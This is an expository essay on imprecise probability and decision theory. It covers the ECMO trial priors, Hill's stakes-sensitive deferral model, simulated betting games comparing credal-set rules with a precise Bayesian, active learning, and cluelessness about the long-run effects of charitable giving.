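The other main objection is that the priors never agree if the class is wide enough. Even a small widening can prevent agreement on the second trial's data. In Walley's model, every prior favours ECMO after the 19 randomised babies only if s, the number of imaginary patients for each treatment, is below about 3.7. With s = 4, expected survival could be as low as 0.69 with ECMO and as high as 0.71 with conventional treatment, so the trial would continue. If the 20 later babies were comparable and the committee counted them too, all the priors would agree for any s up to about 7.4. Without a limit on s, some prior would always favour conventional treatment.

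Kass and Greenhouse accept that the sceptic's prior and thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary". They suggest that investigators write down the beliefs someone would need to consider the trial ethical, and ask whether any reasonable person could hold them. If nobody could, the trial should not go ahead. This test still depends on judgement, but it requires a specific claim that others can dispute. For Walley's set with s = 4, someone would have to defend treating ECMO as though four babies had already died on it, and conventional treatment as though four had already survived.

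## Flood or drought defence: when stakes call for deferring a decision

Whether the priors agreed about ECMO depended on how wide a set the doctors used. The decision theorist Brian Hill argues that an agent should use a wider set when more is at stake. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) gives the example of a government deciding whether to build flood or drought defences. He considers two situations, one where the climate is stable and past weather is a good guide, and another where the climate is changing and scientists cannot justify precise regional forecasts. In slides with the same title, Hill (2016) uses the same payoffs for both situations.

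| | Floods come | Droughts come |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defence | 100 | 0 |
| Drought defence | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the best estimate in both worlds is a 0.6 probability of floods and 0.4 of droughts. For a precise Bayesian, flood defences are worth 60 and drought defences 40, so the government should build flood defences in either world. Hill thinks it is reasonable to be more hesitant in the changing climate. A precise Bayesian can say that the 0.6 is less resilient in the changing climate, but Hill replies that resilience concerns learning and plays no part in the choice. Hill is right if the government has to choose now, but resilience does matter to the choice if the government could learn more first.

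### Sets within sets

In Hill's model, an agent has a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The agent is more confident of a claim if it holds throughout a larger set. Hill compares this to a scientific community with a few leading scientists at the centre, surrounded by all full professors and then by all active researchers. A claim that everyone accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leading scientists agree on. The two worlds might look like this:

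| Confidence required | Probability of floods, stable climate | Probability of floods, changing climate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| High | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns one of these sets to each decision, with wider sets for higher stakes. In the version of the model that allows deferral, the agent chooses an option only if it is best under every probability in the assigned set. Otherwise the agent defers, leaving the decision to a later self, to someone else or to nature.

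If choosing a defence requires high confidence, the government builds flood defences in the stable climate. In the changing climate, drought defences would be better by 20 if the probability of floods were 0.4, so the government defers. Maximality would permit either defence here, but under Hill's rule, the fact that neither is clearly better is a reason to wait.

Climate scientists already report confidence separately from probability. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites findings from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that this warming is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. Hill holds that a minor policy could rely on both findings, but a major one only on the first.

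If two governors use maximin and one has a wider set of probabilities, that governor may have less evidence or may just be more cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. Hill's model separates the two, using the nested sets for beliefs and the cautiousness coefficient for attitude. More data would narrow the sets but would not make a governor less cautious.

### The same beliefs and a larger bet

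*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) uses an urn of black and white balls to show how stakes matter. The agent has seen 15 draws with replacement, nine of them black. A small bet on black gains 15 or loses 10, and a large bet gains 1.5 million or loses 1 million. Both are worth taking if the probability of black is above 0.4.

Walley's model for the bag of marbles can supply the nested sets. Raising the limit on s, the number of imaginary draws in the prior, gives a wider set.

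| Limit on s | Probability of black | Value of small bet | Value of large bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 to 0.65 | 3.2 to 6.2 | 324,000 to 618,000 |
| 10 | 0.36 to 0.76 | −1 to 9 | −100,000 to 900,000 |

The agent takes the small bet if it requires only the narrower set, and defers on the large bet if that requires the wider set. The payoffs are utilities, so they already account for how much the agent minds losing a million. Ten more draws with the same share of black balls would raise the lowest probability in the wider set to 0.43, enough to decide the large bet too. In this case, deferring does coincide with a need for more data, and the model gives a rough estimate of how much.

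An agent with one fixed credal set cannot behave this way, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number never changes which option is better under a given probability. Hill sees no reason why rationality should require the same attitude to both bets. He shows that agents who become more cautious as stakes rise can still avoid any set of bets that guarantees a loss. He also cites experiments in which people's attitudes to unknown odds changed with the size of the payoff.

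### Bewley's status quo rule

In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a well-known rule that uses a fixed set of probabilities. As Hill's *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2015) describes it, the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the set, and keeps to the status quo when it has no such preference. An agent with the wider set for the urn would therefore turn down both bets, and one with the narrower set would accept both.

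Bewley's rule also doesn't determine how much an agent should give up to avoid a decision. This matters for the flood defences, because a region that waits has no protection in the meantime. If both defences would be better than none under every probability, Bewley's agent has no reason to keep the status quo, but the rule still doesn't determine which defence to build. In Hill's model, the agent can weigh the harm from going unprotected against the benefit of deferring.

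### Two reasons to defer

People often defer a decision because they expect someone else, or their later self, to know more. Hill calls this reason extrinsic because it depends on something beyond the options. Lack of confidence is an intrinsic reason, and could lead someone to defer even if no new information is coming.

Hill describes behaviour that would distinguish deferring to gain information from deferring for lack of confidence. Suppose someone would pay a better-informed person to decide whether to take a bet that could win or lose $1 million. If they are paying for information, they should also pay something for help with a $10 bet on the same event. If utility is proportional to money, someone who would pay up to $10,000 for help with the large bet should pay up to 10 cents for help with the small one. Someone who defers for lack of confidence may pay nothing for help with the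 small bet, because they are confident enough to decide it alone.

This test would be hard to run, because few people would bother to delegate a bet to gain 10 cents. It may be easier to look for people who pay to defer when they can expect to learn very little. Hill suggests that investors who hire fund managers may be an example, since managers' results often don't seem to justify their fees. The investors may be paying partly to avoid a decision they feel unsure about. But they may also overrate the managers or want someone to blame if things go badly.

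Hill combines the two reasons for deferring by adding the value of the information to a psychological "cost of deciding" without enough confidence. If the information is worth 30 and the cost of deciding is 20, the agent will pay up to 50 to defer. An economist who treated the whole 50 as the value of the information would overestimate it.

### Does suspending judgment commit anyone to inquire?

A government that defers a decision may commission a study or set the question aside. *Committing to Indecision* (Wagner 2024) distinguishes several kinds of neutrality that differ in whether the person keeps inquiring. Its cases concern belief rather than probability, but the distinctions also apply to someone who won't settle on a number.

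- **Uncommitted indecision:** Uriah, an amateur astronomer, hasn't made up his mind about what came before the Big Bang. He is still looking into it, but he would be just as undecided if he stopped.
- **Agnostic suspension:** Agnes, a physicist, concludes after decades of research that science will never answer the question, and stops working on it.
- **Precautionary suspension:** Jane, a juror, has heard one of four witnesses and is inclined to convict, but commits to staying undecided until she has heard the rest.
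- **Hypothetical suspension:** Luke, a lay judge, believes that an illegally obtained recording is genuine, but reasons about the defendant's guilt as if he were undecided about it.

Suspending judgment therefore doesn't always commit someone to inquire. Jane suspends judgment and keeps the question open, while Agnes suspends judgment and closes the question unless new evidence turns up. If a government's probability for floods ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the width of that range doesn't show whether the government is in Jane's position or Agnes's.

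Hill's rule specifies when the government should defer a decision but not what should end the delay. To suspend judgment as Jane does, the government would have to name a condition for ending the delay, such as the completion of a study or a date by which it must start building. Adding this requirement to the rule seems sensible, since the government could otherwise defer indefinitely.

On Wagner's view, high stakes can also be a reason to keep investigating even when they leave the range of probabilities unchanged. Someone may be right to be undecided on the evidence so far but wrong to stop looking, for instance because the question is important.

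People can also inquire into a question without being undecided about it. In Wagner's example, Richard believes that a film starts at 8 p.m. but checks the programme to be safe. He sets his belief aside without giving it up. A doctor who believed in ECMO could have approached a trial in the same way. This is less demanding than Levi's proposal that people give up a disputed prior while they investigate it.

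### How large are the stakes?

Hill lists five measures of stakes and does not commit to one. They include the worst possible outcome, the best possible outcome and the largest difference the choice could make in any one state of the world. These measures can give different results. If the flood table's payoffs were 1,000 times larger, the worst outcome would still be 0, so the stakes would be the same by that measure, but the largest difference would rise from 100 to 100,000.

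The choice of measure also determines whether an agent can avoid the rule by splitting up a decision. Suppose the agent can build the large bet on the urn in 100,000 steps, each adding a possible gain of 15 and a possible loss of 10. If stakes are measured by the difference a choice makes, each step has low stakes, so the agent takes them all and ends up with a bet they would have deferred if offered it all at once. If stakes are measured by the worst outcome, they rise with each step and the agent stops partway. But then an agent who has already bet a fortune on black would hesitate to risk another 10.

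Hill's model allows an agent to accept every small step and still be undecided about the whole. That may describe people well, but it is awkward as advice, since the answer depends on whether someone treats the decision as one choice or as a series of steps. In the deferral paper, Hill instead infers the stakes from the agent's pattern of choices and deferrals. This is useful to an observer but not to a government that wants to know whether to defer.

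### When deferring is costly or impossible

If no option is best throughout the required set, Hill's agent compares the price of deferring with the cost of deciding. If deferring costs more, the agent acts on their best single estimate. Suppose the cost of deciding is 20 for the government in the changing climate. The government would wait if a year without defences cost 15, but would build flood defences if that year cost 30.

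Discomfort with uncertainty is a weaker reason for a government to defer a decision than for an individual. Someone who dislikes making an uncertain choice about their pension can reasonably pay to avoid it. But officials' discomfort is a poor reason to leave a region unprotected, unless the delay also benefits the people who live there.

Hill describes two strategies for when deferral is impossible. An agent can "respect confidence" by using the wide set with a more decisive rule, such as maximin, or "go on hunches" by also using beliefs they are not confident of. An agent using maximin refuses the large bet on the urn because it could be worth −100,000. An agent who acts on a best estimate of 0.6 accepts the bet because that estimate makes it worth 500,000. Hill associates the first strategy with a governor deciding on a nuclear plant and the second with an entrepreneur following a gut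 feeling.

An agent who requires more confidence when the stakes are higher can end up with circular preferences if the stakes depend on which options are being compared. In an example from Hill, the agent's best estimate of the probability of state 1 is 0.6. The agent uses this estimate if neither option could lead to a loss, but uses a range of 0.4 to 0.8 if either could lead to a loss of 2,000.

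| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Value at 0.6 | Lowest value from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 4,100 | −2,000 | 1,660 | 440 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

When a comparison includes B, the agent uses the wide range, and so prefers A to B and B to C. Comparing A with C involves no possible loss, so the agent uses 0.6 and prefers C to A. Hill avoids this cycle by attaching stakes to each option separately. B then gets its lowest value, 440, while A and C keep their values of 500 and 600, so the agent ranks C first, A second and B last.

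### Would a precise Bayesian wait too?

A precise Bayesian can often reach the same decisions by weighing the value of information against the harm from delay. Suppose the Bayesian in the changing climate thinks the true chance of floods is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and a study would reveal which. Without the study, flood defences are worth 60. With it, the government would build drought defences, worth 60, if the chance is 0.4, and flood defences, worth 80, if it is 0.8. The average is 70, so the study is worth 10. In the stable climate, where the chance might be 0.57 or 0.63, flood defences are better either way, so the study is worth nothing.

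The Bayesian may also defer only the decisions with higher stakes. If the study and the delay together cost 500, they aren't worthwhile at the payoffs in the table. With payoffs 1,000 times larger, the study is worth 10,000, so the government should wait. The fixed cost produces the same pattern as Hill's rule, without using a wider set of probabilities for higher stakes.

Hill's combined model can even do worse than the Bayesian's calculation, because it includes the value of information only when the agent lacks the confidence to decide. In the stable climate, the government is confident that flood defences are the better choice, so it builds them at once, even if it could first get a free and perfect forecast of whether floods or droughts will come. At a probability of 0.6, that forecast is worth 40. Treating "wait for the forecast, then build the right defence" as another option in the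 model would avoid this mistake. This plan is worth 100 under every probability in the set, which is more than building now.

The two approaches still differ when delay is expected to bring no information. A precise Bayesian would build immediately if waiting had any downside, while Hill's agent might defer anyway. Lewis (2023), in *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, criticises a similar habit in personal decisions. Someone may want to be 90 per cent sure before choosing a career but remain 60 per cent sure however long they think about it. Lewis recommends deciding once the credence is resilient enough.

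Lewis's objection does not apply to Hill's agent in the stable climate. The government is only about 60 per cent sure that floods will come, but it is confident of that figure and builds flood defences. The objection is stronger in the changing climate if further research would leave the range at 0.4 to 0.8. The government would then lose something by waiting, without expecting to make a better decision. Unless someone else is better placed to choose, it should build flood defences, which do better on the best estimate and have the better worst case (40 against 20).

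## Simulated bettors and learning programs: does indeterminacy improve choices?

Hill's government builds its defences once, so we can learn little from the result about whether its decision rule was good. A computer can make similar choices a million times and add up the winnings. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng devised a betting game for this purpose in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (1999). In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis used a version of it to compare a precise Bayesian with players who have credal sets and each follow one of nine decision rules. Some of these players matched the precise Bayesian with some coins, but none ever did better.

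### A thousand bets on one coin

Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose bias the players don't know. In each game they see four new tosses and may then bet on a fifth. A random price δ between 0 and 1 sets the odds. A bet on heads gains 1 − δ if it wins and loses δ if it doesn't, as if the player had paid δ for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads. A bet on tails gains δ if it wins and loses 1 − δ if it doesn't. A player who declines to bet neither gains nor loses. Players remember every toss, so they have seen four before the first bet, nine before the second and 4,999 before the last. The coins had biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and all the players faced the same tosses and prices.

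Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, show how seven rules would handle a game in which 24 of 25 tosses have landed heads and the price is 0.55. The precise player starts with a uniform prior and maximises expected winnings. After the tosses, this player has a credence of 0.93 in heads and bets on it. The other players start with a set of priors that runs from Beta(1,99), which gives heads a probability of 0.01, to Beta(99,1), which gives it 0.99. After the tosses, their probabilities for heads range from 0.2 to 0.984.

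| Rule | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | best worst case | decline |
| Dominance | at random among the options not excluded | any of the three |
| Regret | smallest possible shortfall from the best option | decline |
| Pessimist | 3/4 weight on the worst case, 1/4 on the best | decline |
| Opportunity risk optimisation | more weight on the worst case when the range is wide | decline |
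| Optimist | 1/4 weight on the worst case, 3/4 on the best | heads |
| MaxEnt | expected value at the probability closest to 0.5 | tails |

Dominance excludes the same options as maximality in this game. MaxEnt bets on tails after 24 heads in 25 tosses because the range still includes 0.5, and at that probability tails is the better bet.

### Why the precise player earned more

Each player's expected winnings follow from the rules of the game. Someone who knew the coin's true probability of heads, θ, would bet on heads at any price below θ and on tails at any price above it, gaining an average of (θ² + (1 − θ)²)/2 per game. That is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.41 for a coin with a bias of 0.9. A player who acts on a credence q bets on the wrong side whenever the price falls between q and θ, which reduces the average gain by (q − θ)² per game. Players therefore win more if their credence gets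 close to the true bias quickly.

The Optimist rule switches from heads to tails when the price passes the midpoint of the range, so its bets depend on a single number, as the precise player's do. After n heads in N tosses, the midpoint is (n + 50)/(N + 100), which is the credence of a precise Bayesian with a Beta(50,50) prior. The Optimist player behaves like someone who began with 100 imaginary tosses, half of them heads, while the precise player began with two such tosses.

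Maximin declines to bet whenever the price falls inside the range, which lowers its expected winnings by a further h² per game, where h is half the width. Dominance chooses at random at those prices. Its bets on heads and tails cancel out on average, so its expected winnings are the same as Maximin's. Regret declines only in the middle third of the range, and Pessimist only in the middle half. The table shows how far each player's expected total over 1,000 games falls short of what someone who knew the bias would win.

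| | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.3 or 0.7 | Bias 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings if the bias were known | 250 | 290 | 410 |
| Shortfall: precise player | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shortfall: Optimist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Shortfall: Regret | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Shortfall: Pessimist | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Shortfall: MaxEnt | 0.0 | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| Shortfall: Maximin and Dominance | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.8 |

These figures fit the simulations by Radzvilas and colleagues well. The maximin player declined about 77 bets in 1,000 whatever the bias, as the calculation predicts. Among the players with credal sets, Optimist did best and maximin worst, with Dominance close to maximin. With a fair coin, Optimist and MaxEnt should do slightly better than the precise player, because they start out leaning towards 0.5. The difference is at most 0.3 over 1,000 bets, too small to show up in the simulations.

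Most of the shortfalls are small too. Maximin loses less than 2 per cent of the possible winnings in every column. Radzvilas and colleagues reply that small margins can decide which business survives or which team makes a discovery first. That is true in a close race, but players in this game win nothing extra for finishing first.

The differences are much larger at the start. With a bias of 0.9, the precise player expects to win 0.38 in the first game, Optimist 0.26 and maximin only 0.04. After four tosses, the uniform prior has an expected shortfall of 1/36 whatever the bias, and no other way of betting on four tosses has a smaller worst-case shortfall. An agent who wanted to minimise its worst-case shortfall would therefore make the same first bet as the precise player.

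Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, also checked how often each player was losing money overall, since caution is a common argument for credal sets. They report that the precise player did best here as well. Players who declined good bets early on had fewer winnings to cover later losses, and Dominance did particularly badly because it sometimes bet at random on the less likely side. This is a limited test of caution, since a player who never bet would never be losing money.

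### The ambiguity dilemma

Radzvilas and colleagues call their result the ambiguity dilemma. A wide credal set represents ignorance better than a narrower one, which overstates what the agent knows, but the wide set leads to worse decisions because its members take longer to agree. They don't think this is a reason to give up credal sets, and they expect the right balance to depend on what someone wants from the sets.

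The dilemma is less general than it sounds. These players do worse because their priors count as much as 100 imaginary tosses instead of two, not because their range is wide. Walley's model for the bag of marbles, with s = 2, starts with a wider range than theirs, from 0 to 1. After n heads in N tosses, its midpoint is (n + 1)/(N + 2), which is the precise player's credence, so an Optimist player using this set would make every bet that the precise player makes. Even a maximin player using it would fall only 0.2 to 0.4 short of the precise player over 1,000 games.

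They could answer that Walley's set leaves out priors that learn slowly, but defenders of sets already have to exclude such priors to avoid belief inertia, and the uniform prior makes an even stronger assumption. The trade-off is between learning quickly and allowing for priors that learn slowly.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) shows theoretically that taking indeterminate probabilities seriously can make learning much slower. A decision maker guards against the possibility that each observation is almost uninformative. The chance of error after n observations shrinks like e^(−C√n), for some constant C, whereas it would shrink exponentially in n for an observer who knew how good the observations were. The cautious decision maker needs four times as much data to double the exponent, and always infers too little from large samples.

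The simulation results also depend on the precise player having a good prior. A precise Bayesian who started with Beta(1,99), one end of the credal set, would fall short by 15.3 with a coin biased 0.9 towards heads, about twice as much as a player using maximin. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that many precise Bayesians would do worse than the players with ranges. Their result shows that a precise player with a good prior does better than a cautious player with a set of priors, but this helps only people who can tell which priors are good.

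### Other ways to update

The follow-up by Radzvilas and colleagues tested whether players with credal sets would do better if they learned using Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns some belief to heads and some to tails, and leaves the rest uncommitted. Before any tosses, their player puts 0.01 on each side and leaves 0.98 uncommitted, so the probability of heads runs from 0.01 to 0.99, as it does for the other players. A rule for combining evidence then moves belief from the uncommitted part to heads and tails. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the range is 0.206 to 0.976, slightly narrower than the range of 0.2 to 0.984 under ordinary updating. The difference in winnings was too small to detect under any of the seven decision rules.

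In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested two more methods, including Alpha Cut, which discards any prior under which the evidence was less than α times as probable as it was under the best prior. Its supporters propose it as a solution to belief inertia. With α set to 0.75, an Optimist player who used Alpha Cut won no more than one who updated in the ordinary way.

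Their example is the second game, after eight heads in nine tosses of a coin biased 0.9 towards heads. The price is 0.7, so heads is the right bet. The precise player's credence in heads is 0.82, and it bets on heads. The ordinary Optimist player has a range of 0.08 to 0.98, with a midpoint of 0.53, and bets on tails. The Alpha Cut player also bets on tails, though it gives heads a range of 0.74 to 0.98 and tails a range of 0.69 to 0.92. These ranges contradict each other, since the two probabilities must add up to 1. A player with such beliefs can make bets that guarantee a loss. After three heads in four tosses, it would buy a ticket on heads and another on tails at 0.6 each, paying 1.2 for a guaranteed return of 1.

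This contradiction seems to come from the way Peden and colleagues apply the rule. They discard priors separately for each bet, keeping those that make heads probable when the player considers heads and those that make tails probable when it considers tails. Their definition of the rule is closer to discarding priors according to how well they predicted the nine tosses so far. If the player did that, a single set would remain for both bets. By a rough calculation, that set would give heads a probability of about 0.8 to 0.95, and the player would bet on heads under any of the rules. The test therefore doesn't show that Alpha Cut learns too slowly.

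They also complain that Alpha Cut can rule out a fair coin after one toss, and this applies either way. If the toss lands heads and α is 0.75, the player discards every prior that gave heads a probability below about 0.74. That is hard to defend for a method meant to respect ignorance. A smaller α avoids the problem but slows learning.

Calibration, the other method, uses Kyburg's rules for basing probabilities on known frequencies. In this game, the range for heads is a confidence interval containing the biases that the observed tosses don't reject at a chosen significance level. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, tried significance levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, and players did best at 0.5. At that level, players who used E-admissibility, Optimist or a rule halfway between Optimist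 and Pessimist matched the precise player, even though they started with a range of 0 to 1.

Peden and colleagues conclude that Calibration escapes the ambiguity dilemma in this game. After one head, its range is 0.25 to 1. An Optimist player acts on the midpoint, 0.625, which is close to the precise player's credence of 0.667, so unsurprisingly the two do equally well. A significance level of 0.5 is also far looser than scientists would accept, although Kyburg allowed the level to depend on the decision. And because Calibration doesn't update by conditioning, someone could offer its users a series of bets over time that is certain to lose them money.

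### What the test leaves out

All these players receive four new tosses per game, and they see the fifth even if they decline to bet. None of them can pay for another toss or save money by taking fewer. A wide range might be a good signal to gather data, but in this game it can only make a player decline a bet or choose a side.

Letting players buy tosses before they learn the price for a single bet would test this. A precise player with a uniform prior expects to fall short by 1/(6(N + 2)) after N tosses, so the first toss is worth 1/36, or about 0.028, and the fifth about 0.004. If each toss cost 0.01, the precise player would buy two and then bet. One could then check whether players with ranges buy a better number of tosses when their range is wide, which the published tests don't address.

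The uniform prior also suits the coins in the test. Their five biases are evenly spread, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.08, and the uniform prior has the same mean and a variance of 0.083. The precise player's average results over the five coins are therefore close to their expected value under this prior, and few other priors could do much better. If every coin had a bias between 0.45 and 0.55, the Optimist player would come out slightly ahead.

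Radzvilas and colleagues suggest another variation that they think would favour cautious players, in which players also bet on the total number of heads in the test's 5,000 tosses. They say the precise player would start out almost certain that the total will be close to 2,500. That would be true of a player sure that the coin is fair, but a uniform prior over the bias makes every total from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. Changing the coin's bias partway through the test would be a better way to expose a weakness in the precise player, because it would go on giving old tosses as much weight as new ones. However, the players with credal sets in this study would make the same mistake.

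### Programs that choose their data

Programs that learn from labelled examples often have to decide what data to collect. For example, a program might learn to detect a disease from scans labelled by doctors, whose time is expensive. In active learning, the program picks which scans the doctors label next. One common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the scan whose probability of disease is closest to one half.

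A probability near one half can have two causes. The program may have had too few similar scans to learn from, in which case more labels will help. Or it may have had many, about half of them with the disease, because scans of this kind don't show enough to tell whether the disease is present. Researchers call uncertainty from lack of data "epistemic" and uncertainty from noise, which more labels don't reduce, "aleatoric".

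Suppose there are three kinds of scan and that labels for one kind give no information about the others. The table gives the credence of a precise program with a uniform prior, and the range from Walley's model with s = 2. The last two columns use the precise program's probabilities to calculate the expected gain from one more label, first as the fall in the average squared error of its probability for that kind, and then as the rise in its chance of classifying the next such scan correctly.

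| Kind of scan | Labels showing disease | Credence | Range | Fall in squared error | Rise in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| C | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.0011 | 0.033 |

Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish A from C, since both have a credence of 0.5. If the scans were ranked by the width of their ranges instead, the doctors would label B first, then C, then A. This is also the best order for making the probabilities more accurate. But if the program only needs to say whether each scan shows the disease, the next label should go to C. One more label for B cannot change the program's answer, because even a healthy result would leave disease more likely than not. Three more could change it, but would be worth only about 0.007.

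The precise program can separate noise from lack of data without a range. If its credence is p, the variance of the next label is p(1 − p), which is the sum of the noise and the part due to lack of data. The noise is the average of θ(1 − θ) over the program's beliefs about the true rate θ, and the part due to lack of data is the variance of θ. Lack of data accounts for a third of the variance for scans of a kind that nobody has labelled, one fifteenth for C and less than 1 per cent for A. In the coin game, a precise Bayesian's expected shortfall from not knowing the bias is also the variance of θ.

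Uncertainty sampling can do badly when it ignores this difference. Suppose there are ten kinds of scan. Within each of nine kinds, every scan gets the same label, while the labels for the tenth are as random as coin tosses. After one label for each kind, every credence is 1/3 or 2/3. If the random kind's second label differs from its first, its credence returns to 0.5, and the program picks that kind again. After 20 labels for the random kind, its credence would be further from 0.5 than 1/3 or 2/3 only if one label outnumbered the other by more than seven. The program could therefore use nearly all its remaining labels on the random kind, which it cannot learn to classify.

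In 2019, Vu-Linh Nguyen, Sébastien Destercke and Eyke Hüllermeier proposed that programs should pick examples to label by their epistemic uncertainty alone, and reported promising results. Picking by the width of Walley's range would avoid the problem with the ten kinds of scan. But as with the marbles, the width depends only on the size of the sample, so the program would request the same number of labels for every kind of scan, including kinds it could already classify with confidence.

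Most programs don't sort their examples into separate groups, but they can instead obtain a range by training several models and seeing where the models disagree. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes programs that use such an ensemble to become sensitive to ambiguity. With unlimited data, the models come to agree and the program acts like an ordinary Bayesian, even if the outcomes themselves are still random. Disagreement is therefore a natural sign that more data would help, but not a reliable one, because models with similar designs and training data can also agree on a wrong answer.

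An experiment on whether indeterminate probabilities help a program choose its data should compare them with a precise program that calculates the value of each label, as in the table's last two columns. That program would be harder to beat than one that picks cases with credences near one half. The second program ignores how much it has learned, so beating it would not be enough to show that indeterminacy helps.

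A range might still help if that value depends on the prior, as it did for the marbles. One more label for C is worth 0.033 with the uniform prior, but nothing with a prior from Walley's set that gives a scan of kind C almost no chance of showing the disease. If a label costs almost 0.033, someone should check whether the uniform prior is reasonable for scans of this kind before buying the label.

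## Giving for long-run effects: when more data may not settle the matter

Some donors care about all the consequences of a gift, including the most distant ones. They cannot sample those consequences, and nobody can tell them what a gift will have done in a thousand years, the way a doctor can tell a program whether it classified a scan correctly. It is unclear how far any evidence they could collect would help them choose.

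### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything those children and their descendants do is then a consequence of stopping. These effects do not fade with time and are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero.

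Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem for decisions. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The two stories deserve equal credence, so such effects add nothing to the expected value of either choice.

"Complex" cluelessness is harder. The agent has some reasons to think that one act would tend to have better distant effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets save children's lives. But saving children also affects population size, which could be good or bad, and foreign-funded nets might weaken governments' own health services. The arguments that the world is overpopulated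 are not symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the agent cannot appeal to symmetry to set the credences equal.

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) compares the bednet charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each "wish experience" for a critically ill child. The evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the bednet charity saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen does not dispute such figures, but thinks distant effects matter far more. Studies differ on how much birth rates fall when fewer children die. A larger population puts more strain on the environment but may also produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction.

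A very small change in that risk would reverse the ranking. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, saving one life does more harm than good if it raises the risk by more than one in ten thousand trillion, a change too small for any study to detect.

### Why giving and keeping are both permitted

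Suppose, using invented figures, that a gift of $4,500 saves one child and slightly increases the population. If population growth is good in the long run, the increase adds the equivalent of 20 lives, and if it is bad, the increase subtracts 20. Keeping the money is worth 0. If p is the probability that growth is good, giving has an expected value of 1 + 20p − 20(1 − p), or 40p − 19.

A donor whose probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 then values the gift at anything from −3 to 5. Giving is better than keeping the money if p is above 0.475 and worse if it is below, so maximality permits both. As with the small discount on the car, a modest improvement to the gift doesn't change this. If the nets also prevented illness worth as much as another life, with no effect on the population, the range would be −2 to 6, which still includes 0.

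A donor with a range of 0.5 to 0.6 would have to give. The result therefore depends on whether the evidence allows probabilities below 0.475. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that a rational donor's range must be wide enough, and relies on intuition. He is even inclined to believe that the usual charity rankings are right, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

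Greaves doubts that maximality explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both options are permitted, the donor can pick one at random, as with two identical tins of soup. She prefers a rule on which it is indeterminate whether giving is permitted, because the probability functions in the set disagree about it. This rule describes the discomfort better but gives the donor no more help in choosing. She also points out that most people choose a degree or decide whether to have children without feeling paralysed, even though these decisions have the same structure. Donors may therefore be making too much of their discomfort, or it may have another source.

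### Is a best guess arbitrary?

Both papers treat ranges as a plausible response to conflicting evidence. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends that response at length, using the example of a campaign to pause the development of advanced AI. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, or it could help less careful developers get ahead. Someone who has thought hard about such considerations may find that neither the evidence nor any general principle favors one way of weighing them. Any single number would then be arbitrary, and DiGiovanni thinks the person should suspend judgment about whether the campaign does more good than harm.

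The ends of a range are arbitrary too, as Carr objected. DiGiovanni accepts this and thinks the boundaries are in fact vague, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. He treats the guess people would make if forced to name a number as one more piece of evidence, which need not outweigh the rest.

In a 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni gives a more general argument with three premises:

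1. To prefer one act to another for its total consequences, people need grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
2. If they understand the consequences only coarsely enough, they have no such grounds.
3. Their understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts, partly because there are outcomes that nobody has thought of.

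It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on the basis of their total consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still act on other reasons, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate.

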